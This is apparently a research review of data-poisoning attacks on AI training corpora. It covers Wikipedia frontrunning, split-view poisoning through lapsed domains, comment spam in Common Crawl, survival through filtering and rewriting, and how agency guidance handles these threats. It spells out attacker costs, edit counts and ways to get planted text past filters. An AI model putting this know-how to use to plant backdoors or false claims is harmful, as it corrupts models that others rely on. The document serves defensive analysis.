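In Souly and colleagues' largest runs, which used 260 billion tokens, 0.1% of the text is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it is nearly 9 million documents, more than English Wikipedia has articles. If 250 documents are enough at any size, training on more text does not make large models safer, although it would if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the corpus. The extra text also gives the attacker more places to plant the documents.

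Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. Their evidence supports this for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The conclusion doesn't follow for behaviours that depend on the share of training data that is poisoned, or for those that post-training removes more thoroughly from larger models.

### Wikipedia's weight in a training corpus

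Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly control 0.1% of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone. They multiply the 6.5% estimate by Wikipedia's share of their corpus, which they give as 4.3%, and get 0.27%. Souly and colleagues repeat the result.

Both numbers in the calculation are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues treat the 6.5% as a share of tokens, but it is a share of articles. The 4.3% also looks far too high. Dolma has about three trillion tokens, so 4.3% would be about 130 billion, or more than 18,000 tokens for every article in English Wikipedia, and most articles are much shorter than that.

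The researchers may have mistaken 4.3 billion tokens for 4.3%. If so, Wikipedia's share would be about 0.14%, and the attacker's share would be at most 0.009%, less than a tenth of the rate in their main experiments. Developers often repeat Wikipedia's text during training because they consider it reliable, which would raise its share, but they would have to repeat it about 30 times to reach 4.3%.

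Graf and colleagues give a much lower figure for a newer corpus, Dolma 3, in which Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents. English Wikipedia has a little over seven million articles. The two ways of measuring the attack then give:

- **Share:** 6.5% × 0.067% ≈ 0.004% of the documents in the corpus.
- **Count:** 6.5% × 7,000,000 ≈ 455,000 documents.

The attack's 455,000 documents make up 0.004% of the training documents. That share looks small, but even someone who controlled every Wikipedia article would have less than 0.1%. It is also above the 0.001% of tokens that was enough to make a model produce gibberish, although shares of documents and tokens aren't directly comparable. The number of documents is about 1,800 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed.

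To poison 250 articles, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 timed edits if 6.5% of them succeeded. Wikipedia's editing limits would probably stop one person from making that many in a day. Hundreds of random tokens would also be among the easiest vandalism to spot, so gibberish edits would probably succeed less than 6.5% of the time. False statements in ordinary prose might last longer, but in the experiments with prose, it took far more than 250 documents to have a strong effect.

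The comparison also treats an edited article as equivalent to a document written entirely by an attacker. The malicious passage in an edited article might be one paragraph among many accurate ones, and a model might learn less from it.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published experiment appears to have followed a timed Wikipedia edit through to a trained model. Carlini and colleagues followed the attack only as far as the snapshot, while Zhang, Souly, Hu and their respective colleagues put the poison directly in the training text. Developers also extract and filter a snapshot's text before training on it, which may remove some of the poison.

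Researchers could test the whole sequence on a private copy of an old Wikipedia snapshot. They would change as many articles as the timing estimates allow, process the copy as a developer would, and then pretrain and post-train a model on the result. Carlini and colleagues did something similar for split-view poisoning when they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model with a few billion parameters would be large enough for a first test, since most existing experiments showed effects in models of that size or smaller.

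## Whether planted text survives web crawling and filtering

Most text in a large pretraining corpus comes from ordinary web pages, which developers often get from Common Crawl. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Developers extract the text from each page and discard most pages before training, so a malicious page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

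### Why neither defence fits Common Crawl

Common Crawl visits the web about once a month and publishes what its crawler received. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

Neither content hashes nor a delayed release would protect Common Crawl. Each crawl records whatever the web contains at the time, so there is no trusted original to hash. A delay would not help because nobody moderates the whole web and would remove planted text in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues add that a legitimate page can change by any amount between visits, so a large change is no reason for suspicion.

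An appendix to the 2023 version of their paper describes how an attacker could exploit this. The 2024 revision still refers to the discussion but no longer includes it. The attacker buys a lapsed domain that appeared in an earlier crawl, fills it with malicious pages and waits for the crawler to return. The attack uses a lapsed domain, as in split-view poisoning, and puts malicious text in a published snapshot, as in frontrunning. Unlike in frontrunning, the attacker doesn't need to predict when the crawler will visit, because no moderator will remove the pages. Crawl start dates vary, with the August crawl beginning on the 7th and the June crawl on the 2nd, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) for the June date.

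The buyer of a domain can also link to new pages and subdomains. If the crawler follows those links, one domain could add many pages that were never in the archive. Carlini and colleagues paid 84 cents to search ten years of Common Crawl's index for suitable domains, meaning those with many entries.

The researchers did not carry out the attack, but Common Crawl's treatment of their own domains suggests that some purchases would be wasted. One domain accounted for more than 90% of the responses that Common Crawl recorded from them. The crawler seems to give low priority to domains that repeatedly fail to return a page, so a recently lapsed domain would be a better purchase than one that lapsed long ago. The researchers deliberately made their domains return errors, which may have kept the crawler away.

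Filtering can make a successful attack more powerful, because planted text that survives makes up a larger share of what remains. According to the appendix, one megabyte of text is 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. If the same megabyte gets into CC-100, a filtered multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, it makes up 0.0012% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. The appendix gives no estimate of how likely the text is to get through the filters.

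### Comments on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues made such an estimate for an attacker who owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. This attacker uses software to post comments on large numbers of pages and hopes that some of them end up in a training corpus. The researchers' method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

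The researchers took pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced existing comments with malicious questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, and confirmed that software could post comments there without an account and that the comments appeared in the extracted text. They posted nothing on real websites.

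The table follows one million crawled pages through the stages:

| Stage | Share remaining from the previous stage | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
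| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The 3.4% comes from a sample of 181,857 pages. The last three stages together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the overall chance of inclusion is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for each stage support the lower number. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues found was enough to make a model produce gibberish. Most of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

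#### How far to trust the 0.13%

The estimate may not account for pages that require registration to comment. In a separate count by platform, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 (23%) let people post without registering. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, the chance of inclusion would fall to 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take about 820,000 attempts.

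The two counts are hard to reconcile, though. In the main sample, 3.4% is only about 6,200 pages, but the platform count found 60 times as many in half as many archive files. The main sample may have used only some of the pages in each file. A file in the August 2026 crawl holds about 21,400 pages. If the December files were similar, the 100 files in the platform count held about 2.1 million pages, of which 17% had comments and 3.9% allowed posting without an account. Since 3.9% is close to 3.4%, the main sample may have counted only pages that allowed posting without an account. If so, the 0.13% already accounts for registration requirements.

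The estimate also assumes that the crawler visits the page and that the comment is still there when it does. Graf and colleagues started with pages already in the archive, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which pages the next crawl will include. They acknowledge that websites may also block automated comments in ways that aren't visible in a stored page.

The comparison with the 250-document result also favours the attacker, because comments are much shorter than those documents. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. Matching that total would take around 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. Longer comments would reduce the number needed, but several hundred random tokens in a comment section would be easy to recognise as spam.

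Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl. For scale, 3.4% of the August 2026 crawl is about 73 million pages.

### Why advertisements fail

Advertising networks also let anyone buy space for text on other people's pages. But when Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, they found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running a script when someone opens the page. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

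Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most ad slots now filled, but about three quarters of all slots held an embedded frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's suggested topics and stray code, and none of it was written by an advertiser.

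This result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text and could get into a corpus, but the website's owner has to agree to publish it.

### What filters check

The filters removed most of the comments because of the pages they were on. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with malicious ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite malicious comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had passed, but this did not significantly improve survival. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored about 300 times the quality threshold.

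A filter that removes clean and malicious pages at similar rates reduces the number of malicious documents but barely changes their share of the corpus. Even if the gap between 7.2% and 5.5% is real, filtering lowers the comments' share by only about a quarter. Such filtering therefore hinders an attack that needs a fixed number of documents more than one that needs a fixed share.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested whether other filters behave the same way. They used the output of three activist tools: faulty text and code from Poison Fountain, and meaningless pages from Nepenthes and Iocaine. They rebuilt the filters behind FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older web corpus, and measured how much of each kind of text survived:

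| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The results for Poison Fountain differ by a factor of about 500 between C4 and DCLM. An estimate based on Dolma 3's filters is therefore weak evidence about another developer's corpus, and AI companies rarely publish their filters. The unfiltered pages often fail the filters, partly because only 28.1% of them are in English.

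No filter rejected Poison Fountain's text for its errors, although the researchers checked a sample by hand and found errors in 69.6% of the text documents. Most rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

Format could matter more than meaning in whether a page passes filtering. Zhang and colleagues copied the layout of a blogger's home-made crawler trap and filled it with computer-generated nonsense. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages. When the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the filters kept only 16.4%.

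Code filters had the same weakness. Those used for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code contained errors, before and after filtering. The test assumes someone uploads the code to GitHub, because StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories, not web crawls.

### A planted page in a released corpus

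Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in real crawls by searching Common Crawl for eight websites that Reddit users had identified as serving it. Between January and June 2026, the crawler stored 564 different documents from three of them, including 495 from a Nepenthes site and 14 from Poison Fountain. None came from the other five, for reasons that included blocking AI crawlers and loading the text with a script.

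FineWeb includes crawls only up to June 2025, and by then Common Crawl had archived pages from only one of the three sites, Nepenthes. Two of those crawls contained 36 Nepenthes pages. The researchers searched both crawls in FineWeb and found one of the pages among more than 443 million documents. The language filter had rated its text, which includes the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", as English with 98.5% confidence.

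One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that passed the rebuilt FineWeb filters in the researchers' test. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that deliberately planted nonsense can get from a website into a published training corpus. The site's owner planted the text openly to waste crawlers' time, so it isn't evidence of a covert attack. The researchers didn't test whether the page affected any model.

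### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on the four kinds of poison from the earlier experiments with 0.1% of the tokens. For each kind, they put the poison into 257 to 310 documents that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the documents in the style of Wikipedia.

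| Poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier text after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A false or biased claim | Claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived 70.0% of the time, but without the trigger they can't teach a model to respond to it. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors that depend on a rare string, including the kind in the 250-document result. If only 1.2% of the gibberish survives, an attacker would need to get nearly 21,000 documents past the filters for 250 to remain intact after rewriting. Rewriting is much less effective against a claim made in ordinary sentences, because a good paraphrase preserves its meaning.

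### What remained after tuning

Graf and colleagues also poisoned their training runs with claims in ordinary sentences, and the models learned to favour one company over a rival. For each pair of companies, they mixed 40 short questions and answers repeatedly into the pretraining text. They then tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

The main runs used poison that looked like chat transcripts. But a comment is more likely to survive a moderator's attention if it reads like an ordinary comment, so the researchers also tried questions and answers marked only "Q" and "A", and versions with no labels at all. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, all three formats raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 17 to 21 percentage points before tuning. The table gives the increase that remained afterwards, compared with a clean model of the same size:

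| Model parameters | Chat transcript | "Q" and "A" labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

The most natural format had no visible effect on the two largest models after tuning. The differences of two or three points in the other columns may be chance, since each pair of companies had only 20 test questions. In the 709-million-parameter model, for instance, transcripts at a poisoning rate of 0.001% left a larger increase after tuning than transcripts at 0.1%.

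Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, would take a large campaign. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that is about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments. An attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments for that many to survive extraction and filtering.

### How filtering affects the two attacks

An attacker could poison an estimated 0.01% of a dataset's listed images for $60 through split-view poisoning, and an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia articles through frontrunning. These estimates don't account for filtering, and developers may remove some of the poisoned images or articles before training.

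Multiplying the 6.5% by the 5.5% of comment pages that passed the filters would be wrong, because most comment pages failed for reasons unrelated to the comment, while a Wikipedia article is usually well-written prose of reasonable length. According to Graf and colleagues, developers often train quality classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia. An article with one false sentence would probably pass, but one that a vandal had filled with gibberish might not.

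Someone who buys a lapsed domain to poison Common Crawl can write the whole page and test it against published filters before the crawler arrives. If these pages passed FineWeb's filters as often as those with the layout of the blogger's home-made trap, about 92% would survive, compared with roughly 4% of comments posted on suitable pages. The buyer would still need to vary the text. The blogger's trap reused a small set of pages under many addresses, so 179 stored copies contained only 55 different documents.

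With image datasets, the filter that matters most is the CLIP check for mismatched pairs, which should catch much of a targeted split-view attack.

### Trusting what many websites repeat

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences against malicious comments. Developers could remove comments before extracting a page's text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. They could also compare successive crawls and treat new comments as risky. Checking only the comments avoids flagging honest pages whose main text has changed. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter posting rules there would protect many of them. None of these measures would stop an attacker who buys a domain and puts the same text in the main body of a page.

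Carlini and colleagues outline a more general defence, which is to trust only content that appears on many websites. A client might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on at least m different sites. An attacker who controls only one site would then fail, however many pages that site has.

This defense is weak because websites are cheap. At a little over $7 for each lapsed domain, ten apparently unrelated sites cost about $75. Carlini and colleagues compare this to reaching agreement in a blockchain, where an attacker who controls enough of the participants can decide the result. Requiring text to appear on more sites makes the attack more expensive, but also discards more genuine material that appears on only a few. The loss would be greatest in languages with little text online, where a small amount of poison already has the most effect.

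A claim that appears on several websites may still come from a single source. For example, a second website copied the false story about JD Vance's death from Reddit. Comments make agreement even easier to fake, since an attacker can post the same claim on hundreds of unrelated websites without buying any of them.

Developers would also have to decide what counts as repetition. For text, they would have to recognise the same claim in different words and count its copies before the usual deduplication. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on how each developer uses the data, and they leave defining it to future work.

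## What security agencies and standards bodies advise

Government agencies now recommend several of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including trusting only information that appears on many websites. The main document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced it on 22 May 2025 (NSA, 2025). The agencies name both attacks and list countermeasures for each.

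The agencies made no new measurements. In the edition published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the section on web-scale data cites the 2023 version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, so the agencies have endorsed that research but not independently confirmed it.

### How the agencies describe the two attacks

The agencies divide web-scale datasets into three kinds:

| Agencies' term | Their examples | What clients get | Attack |
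|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | LAION-2B, COYO-700M | A list of addresses | Split-view poisoning |
| Collected | Wikipedia | A copy taken at known times | Frontrunning poisoning |
| Web-crawled | None | Pages that no trusted person has reviewed | Elements of both |

They use different terms from Carlini and colleagues, calling the maintainer of an address list a "curator", the organisation that takes Wikipedia's snapshots a "collector", and a client a "data consumer".

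The agencies explain split-view poisoning only through expired domains, which is correct but narrower than the original definition. They describe frontrunning poisoning as injecting malicious examples "in a short time window" before a site with crowd-sourced content takes its snapshot.

The agencies give the same prices as Carlini and colleagues, $60 in some cases and roughly $1,000 in many. They also write that "industry analysis demonstrated" that attackers could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, although that figure is an untested estimate. They describe Wikipedia's snapshots as twice-monthly, which stopped being true in January 2026.

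The agencies call both attacks "reasonably straightforward". That is fair for split-view poisoning, where the attacker buys a domain and uploads a file. Frontrunning takes more work because the attacker has to predict when the software will copy an article.

#### A mistaken summary

Many organisations will read a law firm's summary instead of the 20-page original, and at least one summary gets split-view poisoning wrong. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) describes it as an attack in which "different subsets of the data are selectively manipulated" to cause specific failures that don't show up in testing. In the agencies' definition, the "views" are the same address seen at two different times, and subsets of the data are not involved.

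The mistake is to confuse how malicious data gets into a dataset with what it does to a model. A reader who thinks the problem is a manipulated subset might look for statistical oddities in the data instead of checking every file's hash, which is the agencies' first measure against split-view poisoning. Alston & Bird recommends hash verification, but as a general control for collecting data, and doesn't link it to this attack.

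Other law firms' accounts are better. A&O Shearman explains split-view poisoning through expired domains, and Bird & Bird's *AI Data Security in the Spotlight* matches each attack to the right kind of dataset. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) lists expired domains among the risks but doesn't name split-view or frontrunning poisoning.

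### Checks on address lists

The agencies recommend five measures against split-view poisoning, four for maintainers and one for clients:

1. The maintainer attaches a cryptographic hash to every item on the list.
2. The client's downloader checks each file against its hash and discards any that don't match.
3. The maintainer periodically downloads the data again to look for changes.
4. The maintainer checks that changed items are clean, and removes or flags anything that has changed "in any way".
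5. The maintainer certifies, as far as possible, that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when it was published.

The first two measures are the defence Carlini and colleagues proposed. The agencies don't specify when the maintainer should compute the hashes, although if a hash were computed after an attack, the malicious image would pass the check. They also don't mention how many harmless images a hash check discards.

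Periodic downloads by the maintainer would help clients who don't check hashes. But an attacker could change a picture just after one check and serve it to clients until the next. The attacker could also send the original picture to the maintainer's crawler and the malicious one to everyone else. Anyone using an older copy of the list wouldn't benefit from later removals.

Reviewing what has changed would take much more work than the guidance implies. By Carlini and colleagues' measure, about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022. At five seconds each, one person would need about 250,000 hours to look at them all, which is well over a century of full-time work. Most maintainers would have to remove changed images unseen or leave the review to software, which an attacker can try to fool.

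The agencies describe the attack entirely in terms of expired domains, but the list omits an easier check, which is for maintainers to look up the domains. This takes only a few hours, even for a dataset as large as LAION-400M. A deleted .com or .net name usually stays out of service for about 35 days before anyone else can register it, so a maintainer who repeated the lookups every 30 days could drop most lapsed domains before an attacker could buy them.

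This would also discard far less data than checking hashes, because lapsed domains host only a small share of the images. But it would protect only clients who used the latest list, and it would miss hacked websites and domains sold privately.

The fifth measure, the maintainer's certificate, does little against split-view poisoning because the attack happens after publication. On the day COYO-700M came out, its makers could have truthfully certified every picture they had collected, and an attacker could have started replacing some of those pictures within hours. A certificate is useful only if it comes with hashes that tie it to particular files.

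### Signatures and suppliers' assurances

The agencies advise clients to digitally sign a dataset when they take it in, store it in a signed database that records every change, and check the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, the client should stop training and audit the data.

These steps protect against an employee or intruder who tampers with the client's stored copy. They do not stop split-view poisoning or frontrunning, because the malicious image or text is already in the data when the client signs it. A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether its contents are true or harmless.

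The same limit applies to content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture or other file came from and how people have edited it. The agencies acknowledge that a client can't tell from this information alone whether the content is true. Missing credentials could still reveal that a domain buyer had replaced a picture, but only if the client knew that the original had credentials.

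Most organisations build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another developer has trained. The agencies advise these organisations to get assurances about that developer's data and sources, and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the developer's systems are free from "known compromised data".

The word "known" weakens this certificate considerably. A developer who downloaded LAION-400M without checking any hashes could sign it honestly, because they wouldn't know of any compromised data. A careful developer who found and removed 1,000 malicious pictures might hesitate to sign. The buyer can't easily test the claim, since a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

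More usefully, the agencies also say that maintainers and developers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A buyer could at least compare such results with published attacks. The agencies don't prescribe any methods because they consider doing so impractical while research on filtering is moving quickly.

### Advice on snapshots and crawled pages

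For Wikipedia and similar sites, the agencies repeat two suggestions from Carlini and colleagues, which are to snapshot pages in random order and to delay the snapshot's release. They correctly warn that neither measure stops subtle edits that look valid to reviewers.

The agencies' version of delayed release is unclear. They recommend "freezing edits to content" until reviewers have seen them. This could mean locking the live articles, in which case moderators would need an exemption to remove anything. It could also mean setting the copy aside, but waiting would achieve nothing unless someone also applied later corrections to it. The original proposal includes that step, but the agencies omit it.

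The agencies advise clients to check that nobody has manipulated a snapshot and to use only snapshots "verified by a trusted party", but they don't suggest who that party might be. Wikimedia can confirm that a file is the one it published, but a poisoned snapshot would pass that test. The verifier would have to compare the articles with later revisions, which a client could also do by waiting for the next snapshot.

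For crawled pages, the agencies recommend trusting only what appears on many websites. They also say that an organisation without the resources to check its data should not use web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. This is their strictest advice, but it affects few of the organisations that the guidance is mainly for, which use AI systems in their daily work. Such an organisation could avoid Common Crawl and still buy a language model that a developer trained on it.

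The whole section on web-scale data has the same mismatch. Only the maintainer can publish hashes of the original images, and only Wikimedia can change the order of its snapshots, so a defence contractor or power company that follows the guidance can do neither.

### General measures against poisoning

The guidance also has a section on maliciously modified data from any source. Some of its measures fit these two attacks better than others.

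One measure the agencies suggest is adding clean data so that it outnumbers the malicious examples. They present this as a defense against inaccurate information, and it could work against a false claim or general bias, where the share of poisoned text seems to matter. It is much less promising against backdoors like Souly and colleagues', which needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text there was.

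The agencies also advise combining several models and accepting the answer that most of them give, because malicious data may affect only some of the models. That is true only if the models learned from different data, as in Wang and Feizi's method.

The agencies recommend removing duplicates mainly to improve a model's accuracy, but it might protect against poisoning more than they claim. In Carlini and colleagues' test on LAION-400M, each attack put one picture at 1,000 addresses. A client who kept only one copy of every picture would have removed 999 of the 1,000 copies. A client who removed only identical pairs of pictures and captions would have kept them all, because the captions differed. An attacker could respond by altering each copy slightly, so the client would also need to catch near-duplicates.

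The agencies' advice on telling an attack from ordinary change is a poor guide to detecting split-view or frontrunning poisoning. They suggest that a slow decline in a model's performance probably comes from data drift, in which real-world inputs gradually move away from the training data, while an abrupt change more likely comes from an attacker. But a model poisoned to mislabel one chosen photograph, or to misbehave only after a rare trigger, may show no measurable change in performance.

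### Entries in security catalogues

Security teams also use public catalogues of known attacks, and three of the best known cover at least part of this subject.

NIST, the US standards institute, covered this threat two months before the joint guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks on AI systems. In its section on poisoning generative models, NIST describes attackers who buy domains on a dataset's address list and replace the content, but doesn't call this split-view poisoning. It recommends that the provider publish hashes and the downloader use them to verify the data. It also warns that finding poisoned examples in a large body of training data may be very difficult, which is a good reason to stop them at the download. The section doesn't discuss edits timed to a snapshot.

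MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. MITRE's *Domains* explains that attackers may buy expired domains listed in a dataset and replace individual items. It then refers readers to MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, which defines that technique as poisoning data and publishing it in a public place. The definition is an awkward fit, because a domain buyer exploits a dataset that somebody else has already published. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* is broader and covers any change to a dataset's contents or labels. None of the three definitions mentions timing an edit around a snapshot.

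ATLAS also has a case study on split-view poisoning, which PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* reproduces. The case study classifies Carlini and colleagues' work as an exercise, not a real attack, and notes that they only counted requests to the domains they bought. But it credits them with showing that 0.01% of the data is enough for a successful attack. They took that rate from earlier research, and their own experiment used far less.

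PromptRiskDB's copy of the catalogue's data links no defence to the technique of buying domains, but it lists several for publishing poisoned datasets, including keeping a history of each dataset and verifying published data. Because the catalogue separates the two techniques, a reader who looks up only the first might miss these defences and conclude that nothing can be done about it.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of security risks in web software, publishes a similar list for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, mentions both attacks in one sentence, as techniques that "exploit model training dynamics". This is misleading, because both attacks are over before training starts. Split-view poisoning exploits the gap between collection and download, and frontrunning poisoning exploits the timetable of a snapshot.

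OWASP recommends ten measures, but none is a content hash or a change to how curators take snapshots. The closest is version control, which records changes to a dataset. It could reveal that a picture had changed between two downloads from the same list, but a client who downloads only once has no earlier copy to compare against. OWASP also suggests having a model look up outside sources when it answers, to reduce false statements. DuckDuckGo's search tool looked up outside sources and still falsely reported that JD Vance had died.

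### Advice and legal duties

The joint guidance creates no legal duties. CISA writes in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to read the guidance and adopt its measures.

Binding cybersecurity rules could eventually overlap with some of this guidance. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* discusses a UK bill that would extend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The bill, which was in committee in the House of Commons when the firm wrote, would set minimum security standards for more kinds of organisation and give regulators stronger powers to investigate and enforce them. The firm thinks this "could include AI supply chains". It is unclear whether such a law would apply to a non-profit that publishes a list of links or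 a foundation that copies an encyclopedia.

For now, the firm advises organisations to start with their contracts with AI suppliers. In the contract, a buyer could ask for more than a promise that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. For an image model, the buyer could ask when the maintainer computed the hashes, whether the developer's downloader checked them, and how many files it rejected. For a language model, the buyer could ask which Wikipedia snapshots the developer used and whether anyone compared them with later ones. A developer can answer these questions from its own records, and an auditor can check the answers.
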